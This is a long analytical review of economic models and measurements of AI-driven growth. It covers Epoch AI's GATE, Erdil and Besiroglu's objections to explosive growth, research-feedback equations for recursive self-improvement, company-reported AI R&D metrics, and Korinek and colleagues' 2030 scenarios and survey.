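Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates the date of full automation from investment, whereas Korinek and Suh choose it. Spending on AI buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The computing used to train AI determines what share of tasks it can do, and the computing used to run it determines how many digital workers are available for each task. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses the spending that makes consumption over time as valuable as possible, and in the basic version knows exactly how AI will develop.

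Epoch AI reports that, with the model's default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Models like this one, in which growth is driven only by accumulation, usually predict that growth levels off after full automation.

These results come so early partly because GATE assumes fairly mild bottlenecks. Its default setting corresponds to σ of about 0.61, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 or less. If machines do 30 percent of tasks at no cost and people move to the rest, the formula from the last section implies that output rises to 2.5 times its old level with GATE's elasticity, but only to 1.7 times with σ = 0.3. Epoch AI's researchers say that even much stronger bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration within the first five years of the simulation. The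 best reason they give is that the model's planner invests enormous sums, but this is also where the model differs most from how investors behave.

In *GATE*, the timing of automation depends mainly on how much more computing AI needs for the hardest tasks than for the first ones. Automation arrives abruptly if the gap is small and takes decades if it is large. Users can also change how fast research improves chips and algorithms, how expensive it is to expand chip production quickly, and whether displaced workers find other tasks. They cannot make physical work harder to automate than office work, because the model ranks tasks only by complexity. According to its documentation, this distinction is probably important, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

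### What would have to go wrong

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can replace workers might not bring explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. They rate each reason in words, and the table converts the ratings into percentages using their own scale.

| Objection | What it would take to block explosive growth | Chance that it does |
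|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Restrictions hold across most of the world for decades | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Shortages bind early, or investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Going from the first large effects to full automation takes far more than 40 years | 10–33% |
| Unreliable AI | About a quarter of tasks still need people, and σ is about a third | 10–33% |
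| Faulty statistics | Agencies miss much of the growth and fail to correct their methods | 10–33% |
| Harder research | Ideas become much harder to find, and AI workers are also expensive | 1–10% |
| Demand for human work | People insist on human providers for a quarter of tasks or more, and σ is very low | 1–10% |
| Past technologies | AI turns out to be no better at replacing labour than electricity or computers were | 1–10% |
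| Laws of physics | Fundamental limits on energy or computing bind this century | 1–10% |

They argue that AI would be too valuable for regulation to hold back for long. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out both, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules, such as a requirement that a doctor sign every prescription, which are easier to enforce and can turn a task into a weak link.

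The available land and energy could support about a hundredfold increase in output, even if nobody learned to use either more efficiently. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy people use. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years, so explosive growth could happen before output reached these limits.

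Slow investment is a stronger objection. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this objection fails if the world's capital stock can grow by 30 percent a year. China has managed about 10 percent growth for long periods and about 15 percent at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that peak rate is feasible with AI's help, but this assumes that AI can speed up construction as well as design.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people still do a quarter of tasks and σ is a third. If everything else becomes free, output rises eightfold. In discussing unreliable AI, they say this case could plausibly block explosive growth, but in discussing demand for human work, they say the same eightfold gain would be enough to cause it. Both can be true because the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. An eightfold rise is about 30 percent a year over eight years, or 11 percent over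 twenty.

They consider σ = 0.7 more realistic for what people buy. If a tenth of tasks stay human, output rises about 2,000-fold with σ = 0.7 and 27-fold with σ = 0.3. For production, they rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, mostly between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti's argument implies that these estimates are too high for substitution between tasks. That weakens the case for enormous gains, though a 27-fold rise within a decade would still be explosive.

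Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33 to 66 percent if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives. If the nine objections were independent, their individual ratings would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none succeeds, or about 24 percent at the midpoints. They argue for a higher figure because the objections are related, and AI good enough to get round one bottleneck can probably get round others. This is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how powerful they expect intelligence to be in general, which they list as an open question.

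### Clancy and Besiroglu on the pace of automation

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about how likely explosive growth is once AI can do most or all human tasks. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, while Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent. They define explosive growth as about 20 percent a year for at least a decade, so their figures are not directly comparable with the odds of a single year of 30 percent growth.

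In Clancy's example of steady growth, firms automate 1 percent of research tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of researchers to help with the remaining tasks. Each task also needs 1 percent more work every year because discoveries get harder, so the two effects cancel out and the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. Growth takes off only if automation speeds up or becomes complete. Besiroglu agrees, so they mainly disagree about whether AI will speed up automation.

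Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that economists treat AI as a tool when it would be a new kind of labour. This criticism applies to Acemoglu's estimate, in which AI makes a few existing tasks cheaper, but not to the models in this section, which all let machines take over the work. Edhan and Hellman even give "artificial labour" its own term in the production formula, because it works like labour but investors can own it and build more of it.

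Clancy points to earlier automation as evidence against a sudden acceleration. Firms could build as many cranes, industrial robots and computers as they liked, and these machines freed dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators for other jobs, yet growth stayed the same. Besiroglu replies, much as Byrnes does, that past machines did narrow jobs and forced firms to reorganise at great expense, whereas AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once, and investment alone would provide more of it. Clancy's evidence is strong if AI automates tasks one by one, but much weaker if AI could also do the jobs those workers moved to.

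Clancy doubts that AI will get that far quickly, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may lag behind software, and much of what workers know is not written down, so an AI might have to learn a job as slowly as an apprentice. Crops need time to grow and drug trials need time to show results. Licensing rules protect many professions, and audiences want to see human performers. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, mostly cancels out when both sides get better at it. Clancy says these bottlenecks can together hold back growth even if no single one would stop it, because the industries that AI transforms become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, while the slower industries come to make up more of it.

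Besiroglu replies that with far more research effort, people could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. Clancy reasonably calls much of this speculative. His own list gives good reasons to expect growth below 30 percent, but he doesn't quantify them, so they don't show whether growth would be 15 percent or 3 percent.

Besiroglu expects enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after enough to automate 20 percent. Suppose the automated share rises from 20 to 90 percent at a steady pace over thirty years, automated tasks become free, and people move to the remaining tasks. The formula from the last section then implies that output grows by roughly 7 percent a year in the first decade and 27 percent in the last if σ = 0.5, or 5 and 19 percent if σ = 0.3. So even on Besiroglu's timetable, growth could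 stay in single digits for the first ten years, and a lower σ could keep it just below his threshold at the end.

### Robots and construction times

The most important of these bottlenecks is physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu do not include a robot in their $15,000 cost of an AI worker, although an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, their formula would give growth of about 7 percent a year before depreciation, instead of 30. This is a pessimistic case, because many AI workers would not need a robot and mass production would make robots cheaper, but it shows that the price of robots could matter more than the price of computing.

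*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the physical economy could expand if human-level AI and dextrous robots replaced almost all skilled labour. At first, AI would design the robots and manage the people who build them. Humanoid robots would be in high demand because most equipment is made for human bodies, and many other kinds of robot would follow. Eventually machines would extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power plants and chips needed for the next round. Labour of this kind can be accumulated, but it can grow only as fast as the slowest essential part of the production chain.

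Construction times slow this process even when money is plentiful. If a factory takes two years to build, the factories that open this year reflect what the economy could afford two years ago, when it was smaller. In the simple growth formula, the delay multiplies investment by e^(−growth × delay). With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a delay of one year reduces growth from 18 percent to about 14, two years to 12, and five years to a little over 8. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. The simple formula suggests a larger effect, which increases with how fast the economy would grow without delays.

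People might keep doing some physical tasks for much longer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can take a machine enormous amounts of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies it to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. If computing power has an upper limit, people keep some physical work as long as automating it is expensive enough. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The second condition is very hard to meet, so physical work is a better reason to expect slow growth over the next few decades than to expect it permanently.

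Fast industrial expansion might not show up fully in GDP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes industrial expansion from GDP growth, partly because new products are hard to value and partly because an industry's share of spending can fall as its goods become cheap. Someone who predicts a boom in robots and factories should therefore also say how many robots, or how much electricity, they expect by a given date.

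### Dates

Most of these models predict what happens if machines can do everything, but not when they will be able to. Korinek and Suh took their five-year and 20-year timelines from Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be five to 20 years away. If full automation has not happened by 2043, Hinton's estimate will have been wrong, but that won't make the model wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds cover the rest of the century and apply only if the necessary AI arrives.

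In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, but Epoch AI calls that extremely unlikely and says the model is meant for qualitative insights. The model's link between automation and growth is more credible than its dates, because it applies long before machines can do everything. The model would have failed if AI had automated 40 percent of tasks and world growth stayed near 3 percent, instead of the 12 percent that even the slowed-down version gives.

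Someone would first have to measure the share. GATE complicates this because it bases automation on what AI can do and does not model diffusion, so its defenders could blame a disappointing result on slow adoption by firms. To rule out that excuse, they would have to say in advance how long adoption should take.

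## Models and measurements of AI that speeds up research

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy can grow 18 percent a year without new inventions, because machines make more machines. Research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, could also produce fast growth, and could begin sooner because better algorithms don't require new factories. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. Whether this leads to ever faster progress or only a one-time gain depends on how quickly discoveries get harder as researchers make more of them.

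### The equation for new ideas

Many growth models use an equation for research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = (research effort)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(1 − β)

Research effort is the number of researchers, or of whatever does their work. For a whole economy, TFP serves as the measure of the stock of ideas. For AI, the measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability needs half as much computing to train. λ is usually below one because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing by the stock gives the growth rate:

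growth of ideas = (research effort)^λ / (stock of ideas)^β

If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth.

Suppose a country doubles its research effort, which then keeps growing at the same rate as before. Discoveries come faster at first, but the larger stock of ideas makes new ones harder to find, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The doubling therefore has a level effect, eventually making the stock 2^r times as large as it would otherwise have been, where r = λ/β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call r the returns to R&D. If r is 1, the stock ends up twice as large, and if r is 2, four times as large. Permanent growth requires research effort that keeps growing, and in the long run ideas grow r times as fast as effort.

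Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, or how much growth each researcher produces, and found it falling sharply "everywhere we look". For the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double over the same period, growing 5.3 percent a year, just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Multiplying that 5.3 percent by their estimate of r, 0.32, gives productivity growth of about 1.7 percent a year.

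### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Research effort then rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, and the equation becomes:

growth of ideas ∝ (stock of ideas)^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes only 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into three and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, but progress would be extremely fast until then. With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

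*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily bring an intelligence explosion, because even fully automated research can run into diminishing returns. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring one.

Research also needs chips for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that slow growth in either could hold back software progress. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises total research effort by only θ percent, the condition for acceleration becomes r × θ > 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If AI researchers contribute a third of research effort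 and the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, θ is a third, so r would have to exceed 3.

### Joining the loops

More capable AI can help design better chips, and the income from AI can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. The model has a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and an economic loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

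To apply this condition, one works out how much 1 percent more of each accumulating input (algorithms, chips, data) speeds up the accumulation of every other. Growth accelerates if the whole set of loops returns more than 1 percent for each 1 percent put in. In mathematical terms, the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects must exceed one. For a simple economy in which the same machines do both production and research, the condition reduces to:

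α + r > 1

Here α is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can accumulate, including AI workers. The two terms are added together, so an economy can pass the threshold even if r is well below 1.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and assume 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Five percent can be enough because the feedback loops in software and other sectors reinforce each other, so if the software loop is already near the threshold for infinite growth, a small contribution from the other sectors moves the whole system past it.

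Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production, the loop most likely to suffice, depends on building factories, so the construction delays described in the previous section apply to it in full.

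Davidson and colleagues leave bottlenecks out of their main analysis because, they argue, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a big assumption, and Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether it holds. The six-year figure is best read as what would happen if bottlenecks were overcome quickly.

### The argument from falling research productivity

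Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses the findings of Bloom and colleagues to argue against explosive growth. The post, which predates Davidson and colleagues' model, criticizes Erdil and Besiroglu, whose second argument for explosive growth relies on research feedback. The Foundation argues that if research productivity falls everywhere, forecasts based on self-reinforcing research face a serious problem.

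The threshold for accelerating growth already accounts for falling research productivity, so that decline alone does not rule out acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu use the estimate of 0.32 for r and find that growth still accelerates if α is above 0.68, as the simple condition implies. In Korinek and Suh's version with scarce minerals, α would be 0.9, and any r above 0.1 would be enough for growth to accelerate.

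The Foundation replies that r will drift from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that each additional one adds very little. But r would have to fall by more than two thirds to block acceleration in the case with minerals. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues does not suggest such a fall, since research productivity can keep halving every 13 years while r stays the same. The comparison with Qatar also describes a case in which only one input grows, whereas machines, AI workers and ideas all grow together in the model.

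A more serious problem for the model is that ideas in one industry may not help another. The Foundation gives the example of a pizzeria that invests its profits in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, which ideas about pizza may do little to improve. If new products keep appearing and each needs its own research, returns can increase within an industry but not across the economy. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, the links between sectors would be weak, and the sum of the loops could fall below the threshold even if software research were far above it. Economists have done little to measure these links, so the argument makes the six-year result uncertain but does not refute it.

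The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and finds it hard to imagine 30 percent growth lasting long. Its *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, automated research will expand the effective workforce of each leading AI company from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. The two posts are compatible. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a workforce a hundred times as large raises that effort less than fivefold while chips remain scarce. The result would be a burst of progress that ended once the workforce stopped growing.

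### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop in today's AI companies. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score. By one set of estimates, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The return to research, r, is therefore about 1, and effort has to triple again each year for efficiency to keep tripling. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The feedback loop between AI capability and research can sustain itself if those 7 points triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

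Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit in early 2025, their productivity has risen about 9 percent per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. That would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

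Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, which is one input to research. If that work contributes a third of research effort, the gain per point is closer to 3 percent. But 9 percent is an average, and they believe the effect has been growing. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, and the loop would already have closed.

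The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates of that rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
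| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately because companies now run so many coding agents, and this faster growth raises the threshold again. The conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is reasonable, but one better estimate could change it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

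Spending offers another way to estimate how capability affects research effort. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies of an existing one implies that an extra index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, total research effort rises by this percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For total effort to rise 15 percent per point, that share would have to be between 50 and 100 percent. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

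### What the companies report

Most of the available measurements come from the AI companies. The code share in the table comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the spending figure comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog. The figures for merged code and research decisions come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues cite it along with most of the others. In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of research that Claude "leads".

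| Measure | Result | Period | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80% | 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | up about 8-fold | 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Gain in engineers' productivity | about 4-fold | April 2026 | Anthropic's staff |
| Gain in technical workers' productivity | 1.4- to 2-fold | early 2026 | Workers surveyed by METR |
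| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64%, up from 50% | April 2026, against 2025 models | Anthropic |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% | February to August 2026 | Anthropic, using ratings by its own models |
| Share of research compute used to run coding agents | up 100-fold | six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | about $600, up from almost nothing | February to late August 2026 | OpenAI |

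All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster algorithms improve as a result. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. The most recent figure, spending of $600 a day on a researcher's agents, comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days, on top of the researcher's salary and the chips for experiments. Willison suspects that the steep rise since late July came from access to a new model. If so, researchers chose to use much more AI as it got better, which is some evidence that they found it useful.

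Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with the model in September 2026, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If 26 percent of research tasks needed no labour, people moved to the rest, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, the formula for weak links would give 1/(1 − 0.26)², or about 1.8 times the output, which is less than a doubling even in this favourable case. The Next Web reports that human review has already become one such weak link at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code.

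The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the data as a move to a higher level of performance, with no increase in the rate of progress since. That pattern would fit a one-time gain, but it could also fit the early stage of a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will spread. In that model, the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without self-amplification, for instance when computing power grows quickly. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The pace of capability gains therefore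 cannot prove on its own whether the loop has become self-amplifying.

### The measurement that would settle it

The key quantity is the extra research effort from one more point of capability, multiplied by the other two terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. A company could measure it by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same staff and chips, and comparing how much they improve the training of a real model. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so with the central estimates, teams using the newer model would need to get about 15 percent more research done to meet the condition. Detecting such a small difference would require many teams or a long trial, so it would be easier to compare models several points apart.

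The result would have to hold over several generations of models, because AI may be good at improving only some algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate until the other process used nearly all the computing, and then stall. Companies would also need to publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, so that outsiders could tell how much of the progress came from larger budgets.

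METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous or ever-accelerating progress. Feedback of the first kind has clearly begun, but that does not show whether it can sustain itself.

### Fast software progress with little effect on GDP

Even if the loop closes, the economy might not grow much faster for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. The loop can close with narrow capabilities alone. They expect progress to be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI could become far better than people at optimising code while improving slowly at running a building site, where there is less data to learn from and success is harder to check.

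In the earlier calculation, making all software free added at most 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. An AI company could pass the 15 percent threshold while American growth stayed below 2.5 percent. Anthropic's own economic scenarios include only a small boost from new ideas.

Narrow AI progress could become broad, because a system that is good only at improving algorithms might find one that lets models learn new jobs from a few examples. Davidson and colleagues' simulation makes a testable prediction about how faster software research would affect the rest of the economy. The prediction would be wrong if companies fully automated software research, other sectors reached 5 percent automation, and output had still not accelerated sharply six years later.

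## Scenario sets without probabilities

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Research feedback plays almost no part in the paper. According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

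### How the model works

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, which include management, sales, office work and the professions. The rest do jobs such as construction and electrical work. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group.

Each scenario depends mainly on three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the productivity gain when they do. If the task is reviewing contracts, the second number, diffusion, is the share of contracts that somebody reviews with AI. Workers receive 60 percent of income, so:

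gain in TFP ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task

Acemoglu used the same theorem and estimated 0.66 percent over ten years. The modest scenario gives nearly the same result, 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent by 2030.

GDP rises by 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as TFP, instead of the usual 1.5, because automation moves work from employees to machines, and firms then need more machines.

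Cognitive workers who lose their jobs mostly have to look for work in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage and firms add vacancies only gradually. Cognitive wages also fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so unemployment rises during the transition.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach in mid-2026. The estimate of tasks affected comes from records of how people in each occupation use Anthropic's model Claude at work. The diffusion estimate is more of a judgement. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent because those firms use it for only some of their work. Multiplying the task and diffusion estimates gives 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks.

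| Setting | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a percentage | 35 to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

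The next table shows what these settings produce at the start of 2030.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, against the no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, against the no-AI path | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
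| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, against the no-AI path | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest gain equals ten extra months of ordinary growth. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, when the economy grew 4.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but labour's share of income falls by a quarter. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

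### Where the width comes from

Multiplying tasks affected, diffusion and gain per task gives 0.012 in the modest scenario, 0.054 in the substantial one and 0.24 in the extreme one. The highest is 20 times the lowest, and the GDP gains differ by about as much. All three assumptions contribute about equally to this gap, since the extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many tasks affected as the modest one, 3 times the diffusion and 2.7 times the gain per task. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about each assumption.

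Better measurement of any one input would therefore still leave a wide range. If economists knew exactly how far AI would spread by 2030, the range would still be almost sevenfold. Knowing either of the other two inputs exactly instead would leave a seven- or eightfold range.

The range is also wide because each scenario sets all three inputs low, in the middle or high together. The settings can be combined in 27 ways, and 19 of the products lie between 0.027 and 0.096, less than a fourfold range. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks the technology will keep improving very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume. A mixed case that resembles this view combines the extreme scenario's capabilities with the modest scenario's diffusion. Its product is 0.08, a third of the extreme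 figure.

How wide the range should be therefore depends on whether the inputs move together. They probably do to some extent, because firms have more reason to adopt AI that saves them more. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how strong this connection is, though it matters as much as any single input.

The gain per task is uncertain even today. The settings for mid-2026 come from field trials and leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude puts the gain at 1.6 in logarithms, which means people work about five times as fast. This logarithmic gain is more than five times the modest setting and twice what the extreme scenario assumes for 2030. Economists' estimates of AI's present effect on a task vary more than the scenarios' assumptions about its future effect, and good trials could narrow the range of estimates before 2030.

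### The survey

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic. It asked when AI will match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how much of AI's capability people will actually use. It also asked whether AI will work alone, how much time it saves, and how quickly people who lose their jobs to AI will move into another line of work.

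Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into settings for the model. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Among the 3,259 people whose answers covered all five settings for 2030, the median result is GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3 to 19 percent. For the typical respondent, Anthropic's web page lists GDP 10 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of about 5 percent. These figures probably differ because they come from running the median answers through the model, not from taking the median of everyone's results.

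Survey respondents did not forecast GDP, and whether their answers agree with the substantial scenario depends on which answers go into the model. The median cognitive worker estimated that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours. Answers about the list of eight tasks imply 71 percent. With the lower figure, AI affects about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, fewer than in the modest scenario, and the GDP gain drops from about 10 percent to about 4 percent. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or the eight tasks may leave out most of what a job involves.

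The question about time savings covers tasks that suit today's AI, but the answers enter the model as the gain in 2030, so they are too low if AI improves before then. About 30 percent of respondents think AI saves no time even on such tasks, and 49 percent think it at least halves the time.

Anthropic also reports that about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. This figure does not measure the probability that the scenario will happen.

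### Too cautious about research, generous about capital

The complaint that the scenarios are too conservative is most convincing for research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path. Research receives the same share of GDP in the model with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy richer. Research spending rises by a third, but the increase takes decades to have its full effect.

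The result changes a great deal if AI helps researchers directly. If AI had doubled research effort throughout the economy in mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be about 5 percent above its no-AI path by 2030, according to the paper's own equation. That would raise TFP by about 3 percent, as much as all of AI's effects combined in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues concede that their innovation effects are "likely a lower bound", and more than one reviewer told them they may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

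New ideas do not improve AI in the model either. Korinek and colleagues include any gains from self-improving AI in the gain per task, which they set by hand. The extreme scenario can therefore describe an economy in which AI has rapidly improved itself through research, and Anthropic says the scenario would probably require this. But the model cannot be used to judge whether that self-improvement will happen in time.

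The scenarios also leave out robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Factories take years to build, so the omission matters less for 2030 than it would for 2035. Extending the growth rates beyond 2030 means applying the model to a period it was not designed to cover.

The paper's investment assumptions are generous. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock at the start of 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. At the paper's ratio of capital to output, that is about $66 trillion of additional capital, or roughly half of everything the American economy would produce from mid-2026 until then. This would be on top of ordinary investment. Even the substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion of additional capital.

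Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They reason that much of the new capital will be computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and companies can build in a year or two. Foreign money helps, but somebody still has to produce the equipment. *GATE* at least calculates investment within the model and includes the cost of expanding quickly. When Korinek and colleagues make capital a third as responsive to higher returns, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of almost 10 percent above it.

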